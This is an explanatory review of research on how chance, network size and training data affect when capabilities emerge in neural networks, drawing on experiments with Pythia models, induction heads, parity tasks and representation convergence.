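For the counting task, a network received two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and had to write every number from one to the other. It trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and was tested on sequences of 60. Zhao and colleagues trained 250 networks of each size, and deeper ones did better, as expected. But in networks with four layers, adding attention heads first lowered the share of successful runs, those that scored at least 50%, and then raised it. The average score over all runs therefore also fell and then rose. Among successful runs, the average rose steadily as heads were added.

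The researchers do not explain why the odds fell. Extra heads may make it easier for a network to learn a method that works only on the training lengths. Useless parts also harmed the wider networks found by guess and check. Fewer of the larger networks acquire the ability, but those that do are better at it. Someone who trained only one network of each size might miss this and conclude that the ability gets weaker in larger networks.

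### Two grammar rules that fit the same examples

In another experiment, chance affected which of two rules a network learned. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers with three to six layers to turn statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", moving the first auxiliary and moving the main auxiliary give the same question. All the question examples in training were ambiguous in this way. The test used only sentences on which the rules differ, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where English requires moving the main auxiliary.

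The training data also included statements for the network to copy, some with clauses nested in the middle. Nested sentences favour the structural rule, which moves the main verb. When 10% of the copied sentences were nested, some of the 80 networks got 0% correct and the others got 80–100% correct. Some networks still learned the wrong rule when all of the copied sentences were nested.

With the nested share fixed at 90%, network size affected accuracy much as it did for addition. The three-layer networks clustered around 70% correct and applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks reached 100%, while some scored 0%.

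This is closer to an unspecified capability than 40-digit addition is, since no training question showed which rule was right. It is also awkward for the selection account, because both rules give the same answers to the training questions, so the loss on those questions favours neither. Something else has to determine which rule the model learns, such as the starting weights, the order of the data, or how easily the copied sentences lead to one rule or the other. The outcome then depends on chance, but the selection criterion has little effect on it.

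### Language models with a new last layer

Pretraining a language model from scratch 80 times is expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. They replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then continued training the whole model on a mix of news articles and practice questions from the MMLU test.

For the model with 0.5 billion weights, they repeated this with 80 random replacements for each mixture. When 5% of the training data were exam questions, most runs scored near 0% on the test. At 10%, the runs split between scores near 0% and scores of 25% or more. With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or better. The model with 1.5 billion weights consistently scored that well when only 10% of its training data were exam questions.

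On questions with four options, guessing gives 25%, so a score near zero means that the model did not answer with one of the four letters. The runs therefore differed mainly in whether the model used the answer format. Runs that scored well above 25% had also recovered some of the original model's knowledge.

The split at 10% remained when the team measured the loss on the answers instead of accuracy. They checked this with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results lies from the best-fitting distribution with a single peak. If the results came from a single-peaked distribution, a gap this large would occur less than once in a thousand times. At 5%, separate groups appeared in the loss but not in accuracy. But the ordinary training loss of the 80 runs formed one smooth peak, so two runs could have similar training loss and still differ on the exam.

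The shortcut limits what we can infer about chance in pretraining. All 80 runs started with the same lower layers, including any circuits the original training had formed there. They differed only in how they relearned the last step, and the training data contained examples of exactly that step. Independently pretrained models might differ more, because their lower layers would also differ, or less, because they would see far more text.

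### Ten Pythia models of each size

Researchers can study independent pretraining runs with the Pythia models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new versions of each of five Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 410 million weights. Including the original, there are ten runs of each size, each with 154 saved copies of the model. The random seed changes the initial weights and how the text is divided into training batches.

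Baherwani and colleagues tracked ten models of each of these sizes on a copying task. The prompt was a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, which the model had to supply. They counted the task as solved if the right number was the model's most probable next token in the final saved copy. They then searched the earlier copies to find when this first happened.

All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million solved the task. At smaller sizes, only some seeds ever solved it. Larger models solved it earlier on average, but models of the same size learned it at very different times. In one model with 410 million weights, the probability of the right number spiked to about 0.6.

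Ten seeds give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If five of ten models succeed, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 24% and 76%, and even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 75%. The researchers attribute the differences to the initial weights, but the seeds also changed the training batches, so the results do not separate the effect of the weights from that of the batches.

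The researchers also judged each task by a single prompt, because they found that the same model could learn different examples of one task at different times. Using one prompt makes it easier to locate when a model learns a task, but it may exaggerate how all-or-nothing the ability is, since a model that copies one string but not another has partly learned to copy. When the team tested the ten models with 410 million weights on several strings, only seven copied all of them.

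### A dip that every seed shares

Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether models could complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". By their test, models trained from most seeds could not do this at a size close to that of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied the same task with many prompts and a more lenient test, which the model passed by giving "Mary" a higher probability than "John". Their results were much more regular. After 2,000 training steps, the original Pythia model with 160 million weights chose the right name only 32% of the time, worse than guessing, but later it was right almost every time. Nine runs with other seeds all had the same early dip, to 28% on average.

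The dip arises because the parts of the circuit develop at different times. Early in training, some attention heads copy names from earlier in the text, which favours the name that occurs twice. A head that suppresses the repeated name becomes effective only later. Dahiya and Blondin put that head's weights from the finished model into the early copy. In three models of different sizes, this produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that training eventually brought.

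Over the same stretch of training, the model's loss on ordinary text fell from 3.73 to 2.68. Copying helps with most text, so gradient descent strengthened it even though it made this task worse for a while. Part of the randomness in Baherwani's results on the name task may therefore come from using one sentence and requiring the right name to score higher than every other word in the vocabulary. Chance seems to matter less for the order in which the parts form.

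### Moving attention patterns into an earlier copy

To find out what changes when a model learns to copy, Baherwani and colleagues compared two consecutive checkpoints, the last one that failed and the first one that succeeded. They ran the later checkpoint on the prompt and recorded the attention pattern of every head. Then they inserted these patterns into the earlier checkpoint one head at a time, leaving the rest of it unchanged, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

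The attention patterns alone recovered most of the gain. The effect grew when more of the 16 most influential patterns were inserted at once, so the ability did not depend on a single head. In the copying task, one important head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied. These are the two parts of an induction circuit, and the model needed both. Before the jump, each head had spread its attention almost evenly over the prompt.

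Attention was therefore the bottleneck in that interval. The earlier copy could already turn the right information into the right answer, but its heads attended to the wrong positions. However, the saved copies are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so the experiment brought the ability forward by at most that much. It does not show that the same attention patterns would have worked much earlier, when the rest of the network was less developed.

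Baherwani and colleagues also chose and tested the heads on the same prompt, whereas Dahiya and Blondin used different prompts for choosing and testing. They did check whether different strings depend on the same heads. Of the heads in the top 16 for at least one of two strings, 23% on average were in the top 16 for both, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The overlap ranged from 7% to 46% across seeds. Some heads contribute to copying in general, but many of those the method selects matter only for a particular string.

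### Parity and the number of possible patterns

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues built a task that has one. The model sees 16 random bits and must produce 16 output bits. Each output has its own fixed subset of the inputs, such as the second, seventh and twelfth, and is 0 or 1 depending on whether that subset contains an even or odd number of ones. A transformer with one layer and eight heads learned the outputs in jumps, one at a time, and the order differed between random seeds. In one jump the team examined, two heads together began to attend to the right inputs.

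Adding a bonus to the attention given to the right inputs eliminated the plateaus. With subsets of eight, a model that had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps learned the task in fewer than 1,000. The remaining computation was easy, so the difficulty lay in finding the right inputs.

Subsets of medium size were the hardest to learn, and very small or very large ones the easiest. The number of possible subsets peaks in the middle too. In a companion post, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), the researchers suggest that the model in effect searches through the possible patterns, which takes longer when there are more of them. The idea fits most of their results, but not all:

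| Inputs | Inputs that matter for each output | Possible subsets | Learned within 10,000 steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 70 | Yes |
| 16 | 3 | 560 | Yes |
| 16 | 8 | 12,870 | Almost no progress |
| 32 | 1 | 32 | Yes |
| 32 | 2 | 496 | Apparently not |
| 32 | 16 | About 600 million | No |

The model apparently failed with two of 32 inputs, even though there are fewer candidates than with three of 16. One possible reason is that it then has to learn 32 separate patterns with the same eight heads. The number of candidates for each output is at best part of the explanation.

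A weak gradient would also make medium-sized subsets the hardest, without any search. Consider again the single neuron with equal weights whose slope reveals the hidden switches. If k of n switches are hidden, the slope for a hidden switch is an average that involves the other k − 1. The squares of such averages, taken over all subsets of k − 1 switches, can add up to at most 1, and with equal weights all the averages are the same. The slope is therefore at most

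$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\binom{n}{k-1}}}.$$

This is about 0.09 for three of 16 switches but only 0.00004 for 16 of 32. The gradient is weakest where there are the most candidates, so a peak in the middle is not evidence that the model tries patterns at random. This calculation covers one simple neuron, and attention heads may behave differently.

Longer contexts had a similar effect on a task with a much simpler pattern. Each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before, and the model had to find those three in a growing sequence. Longer rows made the initial plateau longer, and with 512 cells per row the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. A bonus for the three relevant cells cut the plateau to about 100 steps.

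More heads helped on both tasks, and on the parity task many narrow heads did better than a few wide ones. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately, so more heads mean more chances, and their post compares the heads to lottery tickets. But they measured the final loss averaged over a few runs, not how often runs succeeded. Deeper networks also did worse on the parity task. A network with eight layers and 64 heads in total failed where one layer with eight heads succeeded, so success depends on how many heads are in a position to do the job, not on the total.

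Architecture also matters. A network called MLP-Mixer, which learns fixed mixing weights for each position instead of computing attention, learned the parity task about ten times faster than a transformer, though it did worse on the row task. For small transformers on related tasks, *The emergence of sparse attention* reports that the time a model takes to learn to attend to a few relevant tokens follows power laws in the structure of the task, the architecture and the training method. Repetition in the data shortens this time considerably. Much of the timing is therefore predictable from these factors, even if chance also affects it.

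### How much chance remains

Chance plays a smaller role when training rewards a capability often. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their random seeds, on an artificial language full of repeated passages. All 30 learned to complete repetitions by induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so the slowest took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest. This fits what the parity experiments suggested about skills that training exercises often.

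The random seed may still determine how a network does the task. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, studied a simplified transformer in which several circuits could solve the same induction problem. The initial weights determined which circuit the model learned, with sharp boundaries between starting points that led to different circuits. A behavioural test would not detect this effect of chance, because every run passes.

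Broad benchmarks hide most of the variation between seeds. van der Wal and colleagues found that models of the same size had similar accuracy, apart from two of the ten with 410 million weights, whose loss spiked during training. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three models with 3 billion weights that differed only in their seeds, while their scores on a grammar test varied by 1.6 points. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports swings of 2 to 4 points on single benchmarks at 1.3 billion weights, but every model of that size, whatever its seed, failed at a simple problem that required two steps of reasoning.

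Models with similar scores can still behave differently. The Pythia models agreed only moderately on individual answers. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of larger models become more alike late in training, while those of small models do not.

### The minimal model against the results

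The pair model, in which a larger network has a better chance of containing a useful pair, predicted that the probability of a capability would rise smoothly with size. It also predicted that among networks of the same design, some would have the capability fully and others not at all. The addition runs fit both predictions above the minimum capacity, and the copying results are broadly consistent with them. The model further predicted that the probability would rise from 10% to 90% as the number of components grew 4.7-fold, but neither study fitted such a curve. Zhao's 200 runs per size would be enough for a rough test, but Baherwani's ten would not.

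Two results contradict the pair model. First, the model has no minimum capacity, since even a tiny network has some chance of containing a useful pair. But every single-layer network failed the counting task, whatever its width, even though all of them were almost perfect at the training lengths. Some methods probably need one layer to build on another, as induction does. None of the 200 smallest addition networks succeeded either, which puts their true success rate below about 1.5%, though that alone could be bad luck at low odds. Second, the odds of success fell when counting networks became wider, whereas in the pair model extra components never do harm.

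Feedback between components, the alternative to the pair model, would also produce a threshold. But in the simplest feedback model, every network above the threshold that starts with some of the capability should go on to acquire it, and many addition networks above the minimum still failed. The results fit better if a design must first be able to express the solution and chance then affects whether training finds it.

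No one has tested the prediction that capabilities with more cooperating parts appear more abruptly. To test it, researchers would have to compare how steeply the odds of success rise with size for tasks that need two, three and four parts. Baherwani's parity study varied the number of relevant inputs, but this also changed the number of possible patterns, and the study did not measure success rates across sizes.

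Neither study tested the account's explanation of by-products, which is that selection for one ability makes another more common if the two share parts. The Pythia models trained from different seeds could be used for a first test. If copying numbers and completing a repeated word use the same attention heads, models that acquire one ability should acquire the other more often than expected by chance, even among models with equal loss.

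Neither study traced a success back to something present in the initial weights. One could test for this by repeating a run with the same starting weights and changing only the order of the data. If runs with the same starting weights tended to succeed or fail together, the random draw of those weights would be the likely cause. A stronger test would be to enlarge one candidate in the starting weights, as Ding and colleagues did with modular addition. Doing this to the attention heads of a Pythia model would show whether favorable starting weights give a language model its ability to copy.

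## Which assumptions of the selection account fail in real networks?

Pythia models that differ only in their random seeds can differ in whether they copy a string of numbers, yet they score almost the same on broad tests. The selection account explains the differences more easily than the similarity, because separately trained networks should end up with different combinations if each keeps the useful ones from its own random draw. The account also assumes that nobody specified the capability, that components are separate parts with one job each, and that a single criterion applies throughout training. Real language models violate all of these assumptions to some degree.

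### How alike are models with different seeds?

Fehlauer and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of Pythia models of the same size trained from different seeds. They used five seeds for each of five sizes and tested the models on 4,662 tokens. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities move apart. Agreement between seeds went through four phases:

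| Training steps | What the models predict | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens | Steady |
| 16 to 256 | Overall word frequencies, whatever the context | Rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | First use of context | Falls sharply |
| After 2,000 | Better and better use of context | Rises slowly, and faster in larger models |

From step 256 to step 2,000, the loss fell in every model, but each improved in its own way. Agreement began to recover around the time induction heads form. The smallest models finished about as far apart as they started.

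The effect of the random seed differs widely between words, which the averages don't show. Models trained from different seeds end up with similar predictions for frequent words and for function words such as "the" and "of". On rare words, their predictions differ more after training than before it, when they agreed only because each model gave every token almost the same probability. Predictions for nouns, verbs and adjectives also remain more variable than those for function words. This fits the suggestion from the parity experiments that luck matters most for whatever models get the least training on.

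Networks can make similar predictions without having similar components. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks with the same design and training data develop the same attention heads. They trained 50 copies of each smaller design, with two to eight layers, and five copies of each 12-layer design. They recorded each head's attention patterns on 100 prompts and matched the head with the most similar one in the same layer of every other copy. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. The 0.70 probably overstates the agreement, because the best match among eight heads will be fairly similar by chance.

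The heads in the middle layers were the least alike across copies. The residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token, was consistently more alike across copies than the heads that add to it. Different sets of heads can therefore produce similar combined output.

Weight decay also made the heads more alike, clearly in the eight- and 12-layer networks, and barely changed their performance. In the small networks that learned modular addition, weight decay worked rather like culling. Stronger selection may therefore reduce the role of chance here too, although Bali and colleagues give a narrower explanation, that weight decay stops weights from growing too large.

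In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found the same mixture of regularity and chance in how the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million weights, distinguishes the meanings of a word such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In all nine versions trained from different seeds, the attention heads that look back at the distinguishing word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that looked back at it most strongly was in the third layer in about half of the versions and in the fourth layer in the others.

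Agreement of this kind is compatible with random parts if there are many of them. As an invented example, if each attention head had a 1% chance of starting close enough to a useful behaviour for training to develop it, the 14-million-weight model, which has 24 heads, would have a 21% chance of containing at least one such head. The 410-million-weight model, which has 384 heads, would have a 98% chance. Nearly every large model would then acquire the behaviour, and the seed would determine only which head performs it.

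The same pattern would result if gradient descent could build the behaviour in almost any head, so convergence between seeds does not favour either explanation. It does count against a stronger version of the selection account, in which the random draw determines what a large model can do. For common skills, the draw seems to determine only where and how the model performs them.

Different language models also seem to share features. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a single sparse autoencoder that serves several models through a common space. Its reconstructions of a model's activity were 94–99% as useful to that model as those of an autoencoder trained on that model alone. For 590 features, the researchers also compared the inputs that activate each feature most strongly in different models. The median overlap was 0.57, so two lists of 100 inputs would share about 73. Some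 of this overlap may come from the adapters that translate each model's activity into the common space.

Another method for finding shared features is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activity of two models at once. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) used one to compare two models trained separately from scratch, and found that the standard version overestimates what the models share when their activity differs a lot. Some features that seemed to be shared pointed in exactly opposite directions in the two models.

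### Do all networks approach one representation?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks improve, their internal representations converge on a single statistical model of reality, even if one network trains on pictures and another on text. They suggest several "selective pressures" that could drive this convergence, so theirs is a selection account in which the world determines the result and chance hardly matters.

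The main test uses captioned pictures. The experimenter finds the ten pictures that a vision model represents as most similar to a given picture, then the ten captions that a language model represents as most similar to that picture's caption. The score is the share of the ten pictures whose captions are also in the second list. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 picture-caption pairs from Wikipedia and found that better language models scored higher.

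Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with more pictures. For one vision model and one language model, the score with 1,024 pairs was 0.135, which means they shared between one and two neighbours out of ten. With 15 million pairs it was 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest match to a picture of a car may be any other car, so the two models agree. In a large one, the vision model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The score stayed stable when the number of neighbours compared grew along with the collection. A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, but it suggests the two models share broad categories and differ in the detail.

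Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, examined another kind of evidence, scores that compare all the distances between examples at once. Larger models get higher scores even when there is no real similarity. They represent each example with more numbers, which creates accidental similarity when there are few examples. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions to measure the accidental similarity and counted only what exceeded it. For the most common score of this kind, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for scores based on shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which examples are neighbours but not on the whole arrangement, though the correlation for the whole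 arrangement weakened rather than disappeared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of score also differ in what they compare, so the contrast is not purely between local and global structure.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree largely because some of their tests are stricter than others. Two models can place the same examples close together and still disagree about how far apart everything else is. They also found that correcting for the best match among layers can itself remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected score still rose with the size of the language model, so they consider global convergence an open question. They add that in a larger collection the ten nearest neighbours lie closer to the picture, which makes the test stricter and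 explains at least part of the collapse that Koepke and colleagues found.

Convergence is only partial, so chance could affect the details, but these studies cannot show that it does. A vision model and a language model train on different data, so they would differ even if their random seeds had no effect.

### What the training text already specifies

GPT-3's training text contained many sums, so it may have specified arithmetic implicitly. Krakauer and colleagues develop this objection into a general argument against calling such abilities emergent.

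They distinguish two kinds of emergence. In the "knowledge-out" kind, complex behaviour comes from many simple parts that follow simple rules, as in physics and chemistry. A quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed, though nothing trained or selected it to. In the "knowledge-in" kind, the complexity comes from the surroundings, and learning or evolution adjusts each part to them individually. Brains and language models are both of this second kind.

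The argument then depends on how much of the world language contains. Krakauer and colleagues consider three possibilities. Language may be a nearly complete, compressed description of the world. It may mirror an internal language of thought, so that more text supplies more of the ways people have reasoned. Or it may work as a programming language, with the training text as the program. On each view, the more the text contains, the less remains for the network's own organisation to explain. In the extreme case, training would match the network's internal settings to the world detail by detail, without forming any simplified internal model. A sudden gain in capability would not be evidence of emergence either, because a program also starts to work only when its last piece is in place. Krakauer and colleagues say there is no definitive evidence for any of the three.

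The argument does not refute selection, because the selection criterion always depended on the text, but it weakens the claim that an ability like arithmetic is a by-product. If one token in a million of GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens completed a sum, the loss would have rewarded arithmetic 300,000 times. The by-product explanation is needed only for abilities the text does not exercise, such as the 40-digit sums in the addition experiment. The text can also leave the method open, since a sum on a web page specifies only the answer. In the grammar experiment, the training questions fit two rules, and networks with different seeds learned different ones.

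In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Vladimír Havlík argues the opposite, that the emergence is real and comes from the network's nonlinear dynamics. Nonlinearity makes depth useful. If one layer only multiplies its input by a and the next only multiplies by b, together they multiply by ab, which a single layer could do. A nonlinear step between them lets the layers compute functions that no single linear layer can.

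Nonlinear systems can also be very sensitive to their starting point. Havlík cites an experiment in which changing a single initial weight by about one part in ten billion affected the result of training as much as replacing all the weights with new random ones. He argues that nobody can predict a model's abilities from its training data, or the behaviour of the whole network from that of single neurons. A network may miss patterns in the data or pick up patterns no person has noticed, and the only way to find out is to train it.

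This sensitivity is compatible with convergence. Tiny differences decide the weather on a given day next month, but they hardly affect the average July temperature. Similarly, a small change may lead a network to quite different weights that make much the same predictions on frequent words. Havlík's view gives no way to predict which abilities should appear, so it cannot compete with an explanation that does. It is also compatible with the view of Krakauer and colleagues, because an ability can be hard to predict even if the text specifies it completely.

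### Learning from rules that contain no chess

One way to separate the two views is to train a model on data that cannot specify the ability of interest. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) did this in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, using elementary cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule sets the next colour for each, so there are 256 possible rules. Some produce a uniform row or a repeating pattern, some produce apparent noise, and a few produce complicated structures that are neither regular nor random.

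The team trained a separate network with the GPT-2 architecture on the output of each selected rule. They then froze each network and trained only new input and output layers on two kinds of task. One was to continue a sequence of changing shapes, and the other was to predict the next move in games by strong chess players.

Networks trained on more complex patterns needed less training to reach 80% accuracy on the shape puzzles and predicted chess moves more accurately. The rules with complicated structures gave the best results on chess. Some of the noisy rules did worse on chess and on the harder shape puzzles, perhaps because there was too little to learn from them.

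The patterns contain no chess, so training on them cannot have specified it, but the new layers did train on chess games. Reservoir computing shows that a fixed network with a trained readout can do a lot even if its connections are random. The experiment is therefore evidence that training the frozen part on one kind of data can make it more useful for an unrelated task. On the selection account, this should happen when the two tasks share components.

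The networks also learned more than their task required. The current row is enough to compute the next one, yet networks trained on complex patterns also attended to earlier rows. The complexity of the patterns correlated with attention to the last ten rows at 0.66. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this use of earlier rows is what carries over to chess, but they did not test this by removing it, so the explanation remains a conjecture. The structure of the data mattered even though its content had nothing to do with the later tasks, which counts somewhat against the idea that models acquire only what their training data describe.

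### Components that overlap and back one another up

In the pair model, components are separate, and each is either useful or useless. Researchers can test this by switching a component off and measuring what the network loses (ablation).

Rivière and Trott did this for the heads that help with words like "lamb". They scored each model by how well its representations matched people's ratings of how closely two uses of a word are related. The 14-million-weight model explained 15% of the variation in the ratings, and the 410-million-weight model explained 52%, compared with 64% for agreement among people.

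In the small model, switching off one or both of two important heads removed about 21 percentage points more of the original score than switching off other heads in the same layer. In the larger model, switching off the six most promising heads removed less than one point more on average, and it made no difference in the layer with the best score. Rivière and Trott put the effect at about 30 times as large in the small model, and they attribute the gap mainly to redundancy, since other heads in the larger model may do the same work. Part of the gap also arises because six heads are under 2% of the larger model's 384, while two are 8% of the small model's 24.

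One of the small model's two heads was less specialised than it looked. When the team changed "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb", the other head still attended to the adjective, but this one attended mainly to "of". It mostly attends to the previous token, whatever that is, as the first half of an induction circuit does. It helps to distinguish meanings because English usually puts the adjective just before the noun.

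The components that matter also change during training. Switching off one head hurt the small model early on, and switching off the other hurt it later. Rivière and Trott call this "passing the baton". An ability could therefore persist while the components behind it change, but the simplest version of the selection account assumes that training keeps the same components.

Neurons also overlap through superposition, in which a group of neurons represents more features than it has neurons. Two neurons can represent three features if each feature has its own combination of activity, such as (1, 0) for the first, (−0.5, 0.87) for the second and (−0.5, −0.87) for the third. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in that feature's combination and adds the results. If only the first feature is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the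 network gets the right answer if it ignores negative values. If the first two are present together, each reads only 0.5, and if all three are present, the activity cancels out and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works best when few features occur at once.

In this example, switching off the second neuron leaves the first feature intact but makes the other two indistinguishable, since both produce the activity (−0.5, 0). The ablation is hard to interpret because the neuron doesn't serve a single feature. Training that strengthens one feature can also disturb another, as happened in the networks that learned logical formulas, where patterns competed for neurons.

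Redundancy causes the opposite problem. If either of two heads is enough for a task, switching off one at a time doesn't hurt performance, and an experimenter could conclude that neither matters. The selection criterion would also reward each head only weakly while the other is working.

The numbers in the pair model therefore do not apply to real networks, since nobody can say how many components a network has if three features can occupy two neurons. The by-product argument fits real networks better, because it requires components that serve more than one purpose, and the previous-token head appears to be one. But superposition also means that selection for one ability can harm another that shares its neurons, and the four-part model cannot predict whether selection for one ability will help or harm another.

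### When the criterion changes

Developers usually keep training a language model after it has learned to predict text. In preference training, people compare answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. These stages select for something other than next-token prediction, and they start from a trained network instead of a random one.

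Reinforcement learning fits the selection account better than pretraining does. In pretraining, the text supplies the right token, and the gradient raises its probability even if the model had given it almost none. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce a good attempt before training can reward it. This meets Ellerman's condition for selection, that variants exist before selection acts on them.

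Pretraining therefore limits what reinforcement learning can find. Suppose a puzzle takes three steps and the pretrained model gets each one right 10% of the time. One attempt in a thousand succeeds, so 100,000 attempts give about 100 successes to reinforce. If the model got each step right only 0.1% of the time, one attempt in a billion would succeed, and 100,000 attempts would almost certainly give none. Partial credit or easier puzzles would help, for the same reason the simple tasks helped the programs in the digital soup.

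The results on the number puzzle Countdown agree with this picture. The model produced a given pattern of operations well before it did so reliably, as we would expect if selection made a rare variant common. The 2026 finding that this kind of training works on a large enough random subset of a pretrained model's weights also suggests that pretraining makes the necessary changes easy to find.

The later training stages also make it harder to decide what counts as unspecified. Krakauer and colleagues mention an argument that many supposedly emergent abilities come partly from instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what a prompt asks. This tuning may reveal an ability that pretraining had already produced. In reinforcement learning, developers specify the ability they want, such as solving equations, and leave only the method unspecified.

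Researchers can compare a model's internal features before and after the later stage to distinguish a revealed ability from a new one. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) describes a crosscoder that sorts features into those found only in the original model, only in the further-trained one, or in both. Shared features should be exaggerated less here than with two separately trained models, because further training usually leaves most of a model's activity similar. The sorting still depends on cut-offs that the researchers refit for each run, and the design forces 6% of the features to be shared. If a new ability depended mostly on features that exist only after the later training, that would count against the idea that this stage merely amplifies what pretraining supplied.

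## Can a capability be predicted before it appears?

A complete forecast would cover whether a capability will appear, when, and in which training runs. The pair model predicts only the share of runs that should succeed, which depends on a probability p that nobody can measure in advance for a language model. The theories of combined skills predict that single skills appear before combinations, but not when either will appear. The analysis of the hidden switches predicts how many examples training needs, but only because the researchers wrote the task themselves. For language models, successful forecasts come from measuring when a known ability appears under many conditions and fitting a formula to the results.

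### A formula for induction heads

Induction heads have the best such formula. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, counted the updates, or changes to the weights, that a transformer needs before the heads start to form. They found that the number U depends on the batch size B, which is how many passages the model processes before each update, and on the context length C, which is the number of tokens in a passage:

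$$U = e^{13.26}\,B^{-0.37}\,C^{-0.62}$$

With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per update, the heads should form after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens of text. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 23%, but each update then uses twice as much text, so the heads form after 55% more tokens.

The formula is based on 35 models. The team trained 29 of them, all GPT-2-style models with 50 to 350 million weights, on a billion tokens of web text each. The other six were Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. To find when the heads started to form, the team saved each of its own models 30 times during training and measured how strongly the best head attended to the right token in a repeated random sequence. They fitted three straight lines to the resulting curve (flat, rising and flat again) and took the first bend as the starting point.

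The correlation between predicted and observed numbers of tokens is 0.986, but it is inflated because both numbers contain the batch size and the context length as factors. In a fairer test, the team fitted the formula to 28 of the models and predicted the number of updates for the other seven. Over five rounds, the predictions accounted for 77% to 93% of the variation. This test is still somewhat easy, since all six Pythia models share one batch size and one context length.

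The random seed made little difference. The team trained models from three seeds for each of six combinations of batch size and context length, and the number of updates typically varied by 2% to 16% between seeds. A formula fitted to these runs alone has exponents of −0.47 for batch size and −0.59 for context length, with an R² of 0.97. Under this formula, doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 28% instead of 23%.

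The exponents differ partly because the true relationship is not quite a power law. With passages of 1,024 tokens, increasing the batch from 16 to 128 passages cut the number of updates from about 3,200 to 970. Increasing it again to 512 passages cut the number only to about 810, a fall of 16% where the main formula predicts 40%. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that a larger batch helps by making the gradient less noisy, and that beyond some size there is little noise left to remove.

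Model size had no measurable effect on the timing, although the largest model had about 140 times as many weights as the smallest. If the timing depended on getting a lucky head, models with more heads should have got one sooner. The result looks more like the parity experiments with unlimited examples, where extra neurons soon stopped helping. It also seems to conflict with the Pythia results, where models learned to copy a string of numbers at very different times and larger models learned earlier on average. But the formula predicts when attention first rises, whereas the copying test required the right number to be the model's top prediction. In Aoyama's models, too, correct copying came somewhat later than the rise in attention.

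### What the text has to contain

Induction heads did not form when contexts were 16 tokens or shorter. Passages that short rarely repeat a pair of tokens, so an induction head has little to copy.

To find out how much repetition is enough, the team varied two properties of the text. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the passage. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, A and E, are followed by the same letter as the first time, so the reliability is 0.5.

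The team generated artificial text with chosen values of both, based on the word pairs in web text, and trained 60 small models on it. At a frequency of 0.1, the heads formed whenever reliability was 0.3 or more. At a reliability of 0.1, they never formed, even when nine tokens in ten were repeats. The comparison is telling because text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 has exactly as many repeated pairs as text with the values swapped. What matters more is whether copying usually gives the right answer. The dividing line is roughly

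$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378},$$

so text in which half the tokens are repeats needs a reliability of about 20%, and text in which only 1% are repeats needs about 89%.

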